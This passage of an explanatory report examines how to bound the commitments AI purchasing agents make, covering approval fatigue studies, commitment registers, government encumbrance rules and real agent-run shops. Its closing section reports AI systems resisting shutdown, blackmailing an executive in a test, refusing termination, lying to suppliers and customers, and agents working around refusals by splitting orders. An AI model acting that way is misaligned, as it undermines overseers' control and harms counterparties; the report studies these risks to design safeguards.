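The cumulative rule also makes short contracts practical. If an agent limited to one-month terms signs 12 contracts a day at $100 each, asking the manager to approve every one would mean more than 4,000 requests a year. Under the cumulative rule, the first ten contracts use up the $1,000 limit and the eleventh goes to the manager. If approving it resets the count, the manager gets about one request a day and can review the previous ten contracts at the same time.

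### How often do people say no?

Most of the evidence on approving agents' requests comes from coding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent by August 2026.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company test 1,053 paid participants during coding sessions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 participants, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, which the company was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

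Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because they have approved so much. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so part of the drop could come from differences between people with short and long sessions. Testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

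Smaller studies point the same way. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents, of whom only three read prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports had both problems.)

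Another cause, besides fatigue, is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. For purchasing, this suggests that refusing a contract should take no more work than approving it, since a manager who has to write an explanation and find another supplier after refusing has a reason to approve.

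Even with a second approver, most bad contracts might still get through. If two people each refused 13.6 percent of bad contracts, and either could block one, together they would stop about 25 percent. They would stop fewer if the second relied on the first to have read the contract.

A person who approves without reading barely slows the agent down. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the median decision on a conventional prompt took 16 seconds. At that speed a manager could sign more than 200 contracts an hour, ten times as many as the purchasing software accepts. To calculate an upper bound on what the principal could owe, one should therefore assume that the manager approves everything, unless there is also a daily cap on signatures.

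### Do clearer requests help?

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information improves decisions. Their 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The file and the recipient look fine, but the agent has copied raw invoices into the file. The two $600 contracts pose the same problem, since each is allowed on its own but together they break the rule.

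The researchers gave four groups of 20 people different screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

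Giving approvers more information cut the share of unsafe approvals by more than half, but it slowed decisions and led to a few more refusals of legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may have been chance. Even with the best screen, approvers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of the requests were unsafe. A manager who sees one bad contract in a hundred is likely to be less alert.

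A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

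In the first of the three studies, a participant ordering pizza read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. An approval screen should therefore take the price, length and cancellation terms from the contract, not from the agent's summary.

Another possible remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The manager could write down how much a service is worth before seeing the agent's proposal. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites 2021 research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it.

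### Do fewer requests help?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them. A third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

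The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not improve protection. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones, while people with rules blocked about 40 percent. Those with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

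Two of those actions were small purchases. Of the people who approved everything individually, 35 percent accepted $12 of travel insurance and 32 percent a $25 airport lounge pass. Among people whose rules sent these purchases to them for approval, 61 percent accepted each. This comparison leaves out anyone who had chosen "never", so it somewhat overstates the difference. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. No real money was involved, and the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so the results are weak evidence of how a manager would handle the hundredth request of the week.

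The study suggests that a principal gains little by just asking for countersignatures less often. It has to decide some things in advance, for example by forbidding contracts longer than a year, so that a tired manager can't approve one.

What people are asked to approve may matter more than how often they are asked. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently consider the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of whole plans among the ways to reduce interruptions, and notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only one line with a raw command. A manager could approve a plan to buy up to ten services, each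 for at most $1,200 and three months, and the software could refuse anything outside the plan.

### Saving approval for large, rare contracts

The case against human approval is strong when requests are frequent and low-stakes. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced Claude Code users tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. Interrupting can work for code, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version, but it doesn't help once the agent has signed a three-year lease.

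A countersignature is probably the strongest check available on a large purchase contract, because a competent person has time to read it and can ask why the company needs it. Software can verify that a price is below a limit, but it is much worse at noticing that nobody wants the product. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, even as it promotes its automated check. No experiment described here tested managers on large purchases, so this advantage rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

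*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, and prompts that show how recoverable an action is. For a purchase, the prompt would show the last day for free cancellation and the cost of cancelling later.

One of the practitioners described refusing several requests, only for the agent to carry on by another method. Similarly, if a manager refuses a $1,200 contract, the agent could sign two for $600 each instead. The refusal should therefore cover the service, not just that order, and the software should send the manager any further order for the service, however small.

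## What must a record of open commitments contain, and can it be complete?

An approval screen and a stock limit both need a record of what the principal already owes. A payment log is not enough, because it omits what is still owed. Suppose the purchasing agent signed a $1,200 contract for a backup service on 1 March, with $100 due at the end of each month and the right to leave on 30 days' notice. If the principal revokes the agent's authority on 1 July, the payment log shows four payments of $100, while a register of open commitments shows that the principal still owes $800, or $100 if somebody gives notice that day.

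### What each entry needs

| Field | Entry for the backup contract on 1 July |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The principal's company, under its legal name |
| Creditor | The supplier, with the address where it accepts notices |
| Trigger | Each payment falls due once the supplier has provided that month's service |
| Amount still owed | $800 |
| Maximum charge | $800, because the contract has no usage fees |
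| Due date | The last day of each month until February |
| Exit route and deadline | 30 days' written notice, on any day |
| Exit cost | $100 |
| Evidence | The signed contract, the supplier's confirmation and four receipts |
| Status, and who last changed it | Open; confirmed by the supplier on 1 March |
| Who takes over | A named person in the IT department, and a deputy |

The amount owed and the maximum charge differ when a supplier bills by usage. A rented server may have cost $40 so far under a contract that allows up to $500.

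The evidence should identify which version of the offer the agent accepted. In Eberhardt and Habiba's design, an acceptance refers to one version of an offer, and any change to the terms creates a new one. A manager's approval of a 12-month contract therefore does not apply to the new version if the supplier changes the term to 24 months before the agent accepts.

The last field is easy to leave blank. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists as an open question whether an updated agent inherits the contract obligations of the version it replaces. The principal owes the money either way, but somebody has to know that sending the notice is now their job.

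### The life of a commitment

Computer scientists who study groups of interacting programs described how promises change over time before language models existed. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) represents a commitment as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* owes the commitment to the creditor *y*, and *p* is the condition that fulfils it. *G* is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes, such as a marketplace where both companies trade.

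Singh defines six operations on a commitment.

| Operation | Who can perform it | Example for the backup contract |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | The agent signs for the principal |
| Discharge | The debtor, by doing what it promised | The principal pays the last instalment |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the rules on cancelling | The principal gives 30 days' notice |
| Release | The creditor or the group | The supplier waives the remaining payments |
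| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another company agrees to pay instead |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | The supplier sells its right to payment to a finance company |

Delegating a commitment does not necessarily free the principal from it. In the lecture slides for Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, the original debtor "remains ultimately responsible", so the register should keep the entry open until the supplier releases the principal. If the supplier assigns the commitment to someone else, the principal has to pay that party instead, and a principal that overlooks the change may have to pay twice.

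*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out the states a commitment can pass through. At the start of July, the commitment to pay $100 for that month's service is "conditional" because the supplier has not yet provided the service. Once the supplier provides it, the commitment becomes "detached", meaning that the principal owes the $100 unconditionally. Payment makes the commitment "satisfied". If the supplier goes out of business before providing the service, the commitment "expires".

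In this model, a debtor that cancels a conditional commitment terminates it without violating it, but cancelling a detached commitment violates it. Contract law is often stricter. If the backup contract had no exit right, a principal that walked away on 1 July would be breaking it, even though all eight remaining payments were still conditional. The register therefore needs separate fields for the exit terms, because the state of a commitment isn't enough to determine what the principal would owe for leaving.

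### Who may mark a promise as cancelled?

Language models make mistakes about who may cancel a promise, and these could corrupt a register. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models as a shared office assistant. The assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something later, such as booking a room once an agenda is final. Someone then tells it not to. Only Alice, or a person authorised by her or by company policy, may cancel the promise.

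When nobody had told the models this rule, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs after a colleague with no right to cancel told it to. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake, carrying out the promise in 69 percent of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs.

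A register needs a status field. Some models did worse when given an accurate list of promises and the people they were owed to. Gemma-4-12B carried out cancelled promises in 74 percent of runs with the list and 53 percent without it, because the list still showed those promises as open.

Wei and colleagues also had five models keep their own ledgers. Four almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises, but all five recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, in 42 to 85 percent of runs. Adding a one-paragraph rule about who may cancel cut this error to 1 percent of runs or less for two models. Two others still made it in 46 and 68 percent of runs.

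These were scripted office chats, not contracts with suppliers, but they are still a good reason to let the agent propose changes to the register but not close entries by itself. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents that delegate work to each other. The delegating agent stays responsible for the task, and the commitment counts as completed only after that agent has checked the evidence against an agreed criterion. For a cancelled purchase, the evidence should be the supplier's confirmation.

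### Reserving money when the order goes out

Governments already keep registers like this. In encumbrance accounting, an agency sets aside part of its budget when it places an order, so that nobody can commit the same money elsewhere before the bill arrives. Under the Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Wisconsin Accounting Manual* (2015), creating a purchase order reserves the money. Under the State of Ohio's *State Accounting Fiscal Essentials*, a reservation is valid only after the request has every approval and a check confirms that enough budget is available.

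Open commitments can add up to large sums. Pasco County Schools, a Florida school district, had $62.3 million reserved for unfilled orders on 30 June 2021, most of it for capital projects. A list of the district's past payments would have shown none of that amount.

The Antideficiency Act prohibits US federal employees from creating an obligation that exceeds the money available, or from creating one before Congress has provided the money (GAO, *Antideficiency Act*). An official can therefore break the law by signing a contract, even if the government never pays anything under it.

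Graduate School USA, which trains government staff, points out that an agency can also violate the act while staying within its total budget, by exceeding the share allotted to one part of it. Similarly, a principal with several agents could give each one its own limit within the overall stock limit.

Officials who break the law face discipline that can include suspension, according to the statutory text in PEER's *Antideficiency Act* (2019). The agency must also report the violation to the president and Congress and send a copy of the report to the head of GAO, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026).

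Penalties do not guarantee accurate records. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* includes a case in which the Department of Veterans Affairs charged $1.09 billion of obligations to the wrong account in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. The department reported this in November 2020.

Some government practices would be unsafe to copy in an agent's register. Wisconsin agencies often reserve an estimated amount for a year's purchases of one type, but a stock limit has to count the maximum. The Texas Comptroller's *Encumbrance Reporting and Lapsing of Appropriations (APS 018)* counts only contracts already awarded. An agent's register also has to count outstanding offers, because a supplier might accept one after the agent is switched off.

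Reservations for operating budgets in Washington State lapse when the budget period ends, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management (2026). Oregon tells its agencies to cancel reservations for undelivered orders at that point and re-enter them in the new period. If an agent's register dropped its entries at the end of the year and nobody re-entered them, the agent would appear to have room for new contracts while the principal still owed money on the old ones.

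A register lets the software check a stock limit before the agent signs a contract. Suppose the limit is $50,000, and the register lists $47,600 of open commitments and $1,200 reserved for an offer that a supplier has not answered. Another $1,200 contract would bring the total to $50,000, so the software allows it. It then refuses even a $100 order until the principal pays an instalment or the supplier confirms the offer is closed.

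Eberhardt and Habiba's software would reserve the money, record the acceptance and queue the outgoing message in a single database operation. A crash therefore cannot leave an order that was sent but never entered in the register. After a crash, the software can resend the queued message without reserving the money again.

### Four rules for opening and closing entries

Wang and colleagues propose four rules for testing agents, which also work as rules for a register.

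- **R1: Check before acting.** Before an agent does anything consequential, software checks its authority, its budget and any evidence it needs, and records the decision. The software can allow the action, refuse it, hold it until missing information arrives, or refer it to a person. It never treats an unknown answer as a yes.
- **R2: Create commitments through an authorised procedure.** A promise written by a model is not automatically a valid commitment. The agreed procedure has to establish who owes what to whom, on what conditions and by when, what evidence will count, and how the parties can get out.
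- **R3: Revoke future authority but keep existing obligations.** Revocation works forward only, as described at the start.
- **R4: Close cases explicitly.** A case counts as fulfilled only when the parties have accepted evidence of the outcome, and every obligation has been met or validly transferred.

R1 is useful for shutdowns because the software repeats every check when a held order's missing information arrives. If the principal has revoked the agent's authority in the meantime, the software refuses the order.

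R2 is a sound rule for what an agent's software should permit, but it does not determine what the principal owes. Suppose the agent emails the backup supplier that the company will stay for another year. Under R2 this is not a valid commitment, but the supplier may be able to enforce it through apparent authority. The register should list such promises separately as disputed claims and count them at their maximum amount.

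R4 separates closing a case from fulfilling it. A case can also end as failed, cancelled, breached, disputed or unresolved, and the principal may still owe money afterwards. The travel agent mentioned at the start closed its case without fulfilling it when it marked its trip complete while an old booking hold was unresolved.

Wang and colleagues turned parts of these rules into seven small test cases. In one, a new agent replaces an old one whose authority the principal has revoked. The correct result is that the old agent's commitment stays on the record, and the new agent cannot act until it receives its own authority. Another case checks that the software does not simply resend an order whose outcome is unknown. A reference program gives the right answers in all seven cases, but it works on prepared inputs and has not been used to test live agents.

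### What makes a register complete?

A register is complete if it contains every commitment that binds the principal. *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (2014) assumes an "institutional agent" that can observe and record every interaction, which would be enough to make the register complete. A company can approximate this only for the routes it controls. For example, the journal that Nandi and colleagues designed accounts for every payment made through their service, but not for any that bypass it.

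**Promises by email or voice** are a likely gap in the record, because an agent can make them without using the ordering software. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Without tools, four small open models promised something they could not do, or claimed to have already done it, in 46 percent of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4 percent. When the small models had a scheduling tool, they still failed to use it for about 8 percent of the promises that required it.

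Those promises were about reminders, not purchases, but a register that recorded only tool use would have missed them. In the same way, an agent that negotiates by email could agree to a renewal that the register never records.

Software can search messages and call transcripts for promises. When Tang and colleagues compared their detector with human judgements, 94 percent of the responses it flagged contained a promise about the future, but it missed 31 percent of the responses that contained one. A search like this is worth running after an agent is cut off, though it cannot show that the record is complete.

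It is safer to agree with suppliers that the principal's own software must confirm every order. Each confirmation can carry a number from the register, so staff can refuse to pay for orders without one.

**Charges through other accounts** should show up in bank and card statements, if the principal knows which accounts to check. A subscription that renews once a year will usually be missing from last month's statements, so the search should cover at least 12 months. A free trial that has not yet become a paid subscription will not appear, but there may be a welcome email in the agent's mailbox.

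The principal can also ask each supplier for a list of open orders and compare it with the register. If an order appears only in the supplier's list, the principal should count it at full price until the two sides settle whether it is valid. If an order appears only in the register, the supplier may never have received it or may not have processed it yet, so the principal should keep the entry until the supplier confirms that the order will not go ahead.

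This check cannot find everything, because the principal cannot ask a supplier it has never heard of.

Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many contracts are missing from both. Suppose the register lists 342 live contracts, and an independent search of incoming invoices finds 200, of which 190, or 95 percent, are in the register. If the register also contains 95 percent of all contracts, there are 342 ÷ 0.95 = 360 in total. The two sources together contain 352, so about eight are still missing, which would add about $4,800 at the average of $600 each. The estimate is too low if contracts missing from the register are also less likely to produce invoices, as with free trials.

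### Winding down after the cut-off

Once the agent is off, the principal can work through four steps.

1. **Freeze.** Block new orders, and save a copy of the register as it stood at the cut-off. Keep the agent's mailbox open to receive late confirmations, and keep the company's payment accounts working, because cancelling a card could cause missed payments on contracts the principal wants to keep.
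2. **Reconcile.** Compare the register with bank statements, messages and suppliers' records, and add whatever is missing. This may take weeks, so urgent cancellations should not wait for it.
3. **Rank by exit deadline.** Put first anything that could become more expensive at any moment, such as an offer that a supplier could accept or a server that charges by the hour.
4. **Cancel, perform or transfer.** Choose the cheapest way out of each commitment, unless the principal still needs what it is paying for.

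The table ranks five commitments that the purchasing agent might leave behind.

| Commitment | Deadline | Action | Cost if done today | Cost if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered offer to buy a $1,200 service | Any moment | Withdraw | $0 | $1,200 |
| $900 hotel booking | Tomorrow | Cancel | $0 | $900 |
| 12-month contract about to renew | In four days | Cancel the renewal | $0 | $1,200 |
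| Backup service with eight months left | None, but each day adds about $3 | Give 30 days' notice | $100 | $800 |
| Contract with six months left and no exit right | None | Transfer to a company that will pay $70 of the $100 a month | $180 | $600 |

Acting today costs $280, while doing nothing could cost $4,700. If one person handles the cancellations one at a time, working in order of deadline will meet every deadline if any order can. If there is not time for all of them, the person should skip those that would cost least to miss.

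The principal should perform a contract if it still needs the service, or if leaving would cost as much as staying. For example, if a contract requires 30 days' notice and has two weeks left, cancelling it would save nothing.

Some suppliers will dispute what the principal owes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts for high-value commitments name an arbitrator, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period, but notes that this process works only at human speed. Until the supplier agrees or the arbitrator decides, the entry should stay open at its maximum amount, with the money still reserved.

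## Which commitments escape these limits?

Spending limits and registers work on commitments that have a price, but much of what a business owes has no price when somebody agrees to it. The humans who set up an agent may also take on larger commitments than the agent does. A shop in San Francisco shows both problems.

### A $100,000 budget and a $270,000 lease

Andon Labs is a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop selling books, candles and snacks, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. According to Observer, the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all. They gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. SFist (2026) reports that Luna's only instructions were to spend less than the $100,000 and make a profit.

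Luna chose the stock and prices, hired contractors through Yelp, and recruited staff through online ads and phone interviews. Observer mentions two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires (2026) reports three hires before August. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

The shop has lost money. Soon after the shop opened, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to the German trade site etailment. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model behind Luna had cost about as much.

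Luna had therefore stayed within its limit. But if the lease began in April, Andon Labs still had 31 months of rent to pay, or $232,500, almost four times what Luna had left. The original $100,000 would have covered only 13 months of rent, even if Luna had spent nothing on stock and wages.

The humans made the longest commitment, the lease, themselves before Luna started work. The rent is the same with or without Luna, so it does not belong in *K*, and stopping Luna would cost fairly little. The staff could probably manage without it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who describes more or less running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Even so, Backlund told Observer that he hopes to keep Luna going for the whole lease.

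### What Luna's employer owes

In August, Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

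Barmann (2026) adds in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the worker had once bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew permission. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

A budget counts wages once they are paid, but an employer also has duties that never appear as purchases. Etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves watched for it. Barmann also links to an April report that Luna was paying female employees less. A claim for unpaid overtime or unequal pay costs nothing until somebody brings it, and switching Luna off would not prevent a claim over what it had already done.

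The handbook could also create obligations, since some US courts treat promises in an employee handbook as binding on the employer. An agent that writes a handbook may be making promises to every worker.

### A party for 150 at the Stockholm café

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona is the manager. Andon Labs signed the lease here too, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona then arranged contracts for electricity and internet and opened accounts with wholesalers (Associated Press, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, 2026).

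*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that a starting budget of 300,000 kronor had fallen to 18,486 in under three months, by the time of a visit in June. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still open in November but made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

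Mona also booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. A spending limit would not have applied to this booking, because the café had promised to serve people rather than to pay anyone. If Andon Labs had shut Mona down the next day, the baristas might have learned of the event only when the guests arrived.

The same job offer from an agent can also cost much more to undo if the worker lives in Sweden rather than San Francisco. Under Swedish law, an employer needs objective reasons to dismiss a permanent employee and has to give at least a month's notice.

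### Promises that enter the register at $0

In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists art consignment deals among the things it approved without asking a human. In a consignment deal, a shop displays an artist's work and pays the artist only if it sells. The deal costs nothing to sign, so no payment limit would block it. But the shop must then return any unsold work and may have to pay for work that gets damaged.

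Many other promises look free in the same way.

| Promise | Registers at signing as | What the principal might owe later |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | $0 until the first payday | Wages, notice pay, claims over how the agent treated the worker |
| Exclusivity | $0 | The extra cost of not buying elsewhere |
| Confidentiality | $0 | Compensation for a leak, perhaps years later |
| Warranty | $0 | Repairs or refunds on everything sold |
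| Responsibility for harm | $0 | Compensation with no fixed maximum |
| Informal promise | $0 | Whatever somebody lost by relying on it |

The cost of **exclusivity** can be roughly estimated. Suppose the purchasing agent promises to buy all the company's cloud storage from one supplier for two years, and the company spends $3,000 a month on it. If a rival later charges 20 percent less, the promise costs the company $600 a month, or up to $14,400 over the two years, even if the agent is shut off before then.

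**Confidentiality** is hard to maintain after a shutdown. If the principal deletes the agent's memory, it may delete the only record of what the agent promised to keep secret. If it copies the memory into a replacement agent, that might break the promise.

**Warranties** matter for agents that sell. In the US, a seller can give a warranty without using the word, for example by describing a lamp as waterproof. Suppose an agent sells 500 lamps at $80 each and promises a refund if one fails within two years. If 3 percent fail, refunds will cost $1,200. If a shared defect makes them all fail, refunds will cost $40,000. A stock limit would have to count the $40,000, but a shop that reserved that much would have to set aside all its revenue from the lamps.

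Liability for harm to customers or bystanders is even harder to estimate, because no contract caps it. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics in Stockholm, asked in comments to the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. Whoever was to blame, the claim could exceed the price of the sandwich.

### The C$650 answer in *Moffatt v Air Canada*

The best-known case on an informal promise by a chatbot is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy, which the chatbot's answer had linked to, did not allow applications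 after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal pointed out that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal based this on negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes a financial loss to someone who relies on it. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot could make a contract, so a rule against signing contracts would not have protected Air Canada. The award was small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many people. If 1,000 customers had each lost as much, the total would have been about C$650,000.

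Later courts have differed, as the German and Hangzhou chatbot cases described earlier show. Those cases concern statements to users, not commitments by purchasing agents, but a supplier could bring the same kind of claim if it spent money because an agent had assured it that an order was coming.

### Other ways to limit unpriced promises

**Forbidding a whole category of commitment** works well when software can recognise commitments of that kind. An agent that can only fill in an order form cannot hire anyone or promise exclusivity, but one with an email account can do both in a single message. The principal therefore also has to tell counterparties that such promises need a human signature.

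Andon Labs put the lease and the employment contracts in its own name, but other businesses may be less careful. In September, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform, Pion, to outsiders, with a waiting list. According to Slashdot, Pion gives agents access to email, phone and banking, which is enough to make every promise in the table.

**Standard terms** let the agent fill in the price, quantity and dates but not change anything else. This is practical for a seller, but a buyer often has to accept the supplier's terms. Those may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the supplier's losses if somebody sues it. A lawyer can read the terms of the 20 suppliers the company uses most and let the agent deal only with those. If a supplier changes its terms, the agent should stop until somebody has read the new version.

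**Liability caps** limit how much can be owed on an unpriced promise. Many business contracts cap each side's liability at one year's fees, which would be $1,200 for each of the purchasing agent's contracts. Across 360 contracts, the caps total $432,000, on top of the $216,000 in remaining payments. The principal is very unlikely to face the maximum claim on every contract, but one error repeated by the agent could affect many of them.

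A cap binds only those who agree to it, so it does not limit what is owed to an injured bystander. The law also restricts what a cap can cover. English law, for example, does not let a business limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

**Insurance** suits rare, large claims, such as food poisoning. The principal would pay the first part of each claim, say $10,000, and the insurer would pay the rest up to the policy's limit. Insurance does not cover ordinary debts such as rent, and policies often exclude liabilities that a business has only because it promised to take them on. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has also offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026, so a principal's existing policy may not cover its agent.

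Some insurance policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. A principal who cancels such a policy when shutting down an agent may be uninsured if a customer sues a year later over the agent's conduct. To stay covered, the principal has to keep the policy going or buy an extension for late claims.

### Could an agent make itself costly to remove?

So far, the agent has been careless at worst, but the theory of corrigibility gives a reason to consider an agent that gets around the limits deliberately. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death or care about itself, because it cannot pursue the goal afterwards.

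An agent could act on this reason without disobeying anyone, by taking on commitments that would lose their value without the agent. Each one raises the stopping cost *K*, so the operator would wait longer before switching the agent off.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses this kind of incentive by examining an agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown, so that it would gain nothing by preventing it. But the agent would also have no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Similarly, an indifferent purchasing agent would have no motive to entrench itself, but also no reason to keep exit costs low. It would still need limits on its commitments, because it might accept a three-year contract to save a dollar.

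For an agent to entrench itself through contracts, it would have to prefer staying on, understand that exit costs influence its operator, and plan far enough ahead to use this. There is some evidence for the first condition. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research had models solve maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

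Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 with instructions stating that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task. Unclear instructions could also lead a purchasing agent to resist shutdown, so the principal should state that stopping takes priority over any unfinished order.

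Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes behavior closer to entrenchment. In a fictional company, models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, trying to make its replacement damaging for the executive. But the researchers had deliberately left it few other options, and it threatened the executive with a scandal rather than a debt.

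The evidence from 2026 is thinner. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, before a conference. When one asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused. Petersson raised the possibility of a self-preservation instinct. But Vendo also refused to act on a forged letter from the hotel, and an agent that shut down for anybody who asked would be easy to sabotage. A better test would be whether it refused people who had the authority to stop it.

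Business simulations have produced plenty of dishonesty but little that resembles entrenchment. In one, an agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, according to the Associated Press. Petersson has also said that more ruthless models made more money in tests, etailment reports. An agent like that could leave its principal with unpaid refunds and misled suppliers just by pursuing profit.

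In another simulation, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite of entrenching itself and tried to close its vending business, having wrongly concluded that it had failed. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging a $2 daily fee, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a crime.

### Telling entrenchment from forgetfulness

A more mundane explanation for the excess orders at Andon Labs' businesses is that the agents lost track of what they had bought. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that Mona forgets earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).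 Vendo recorded items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

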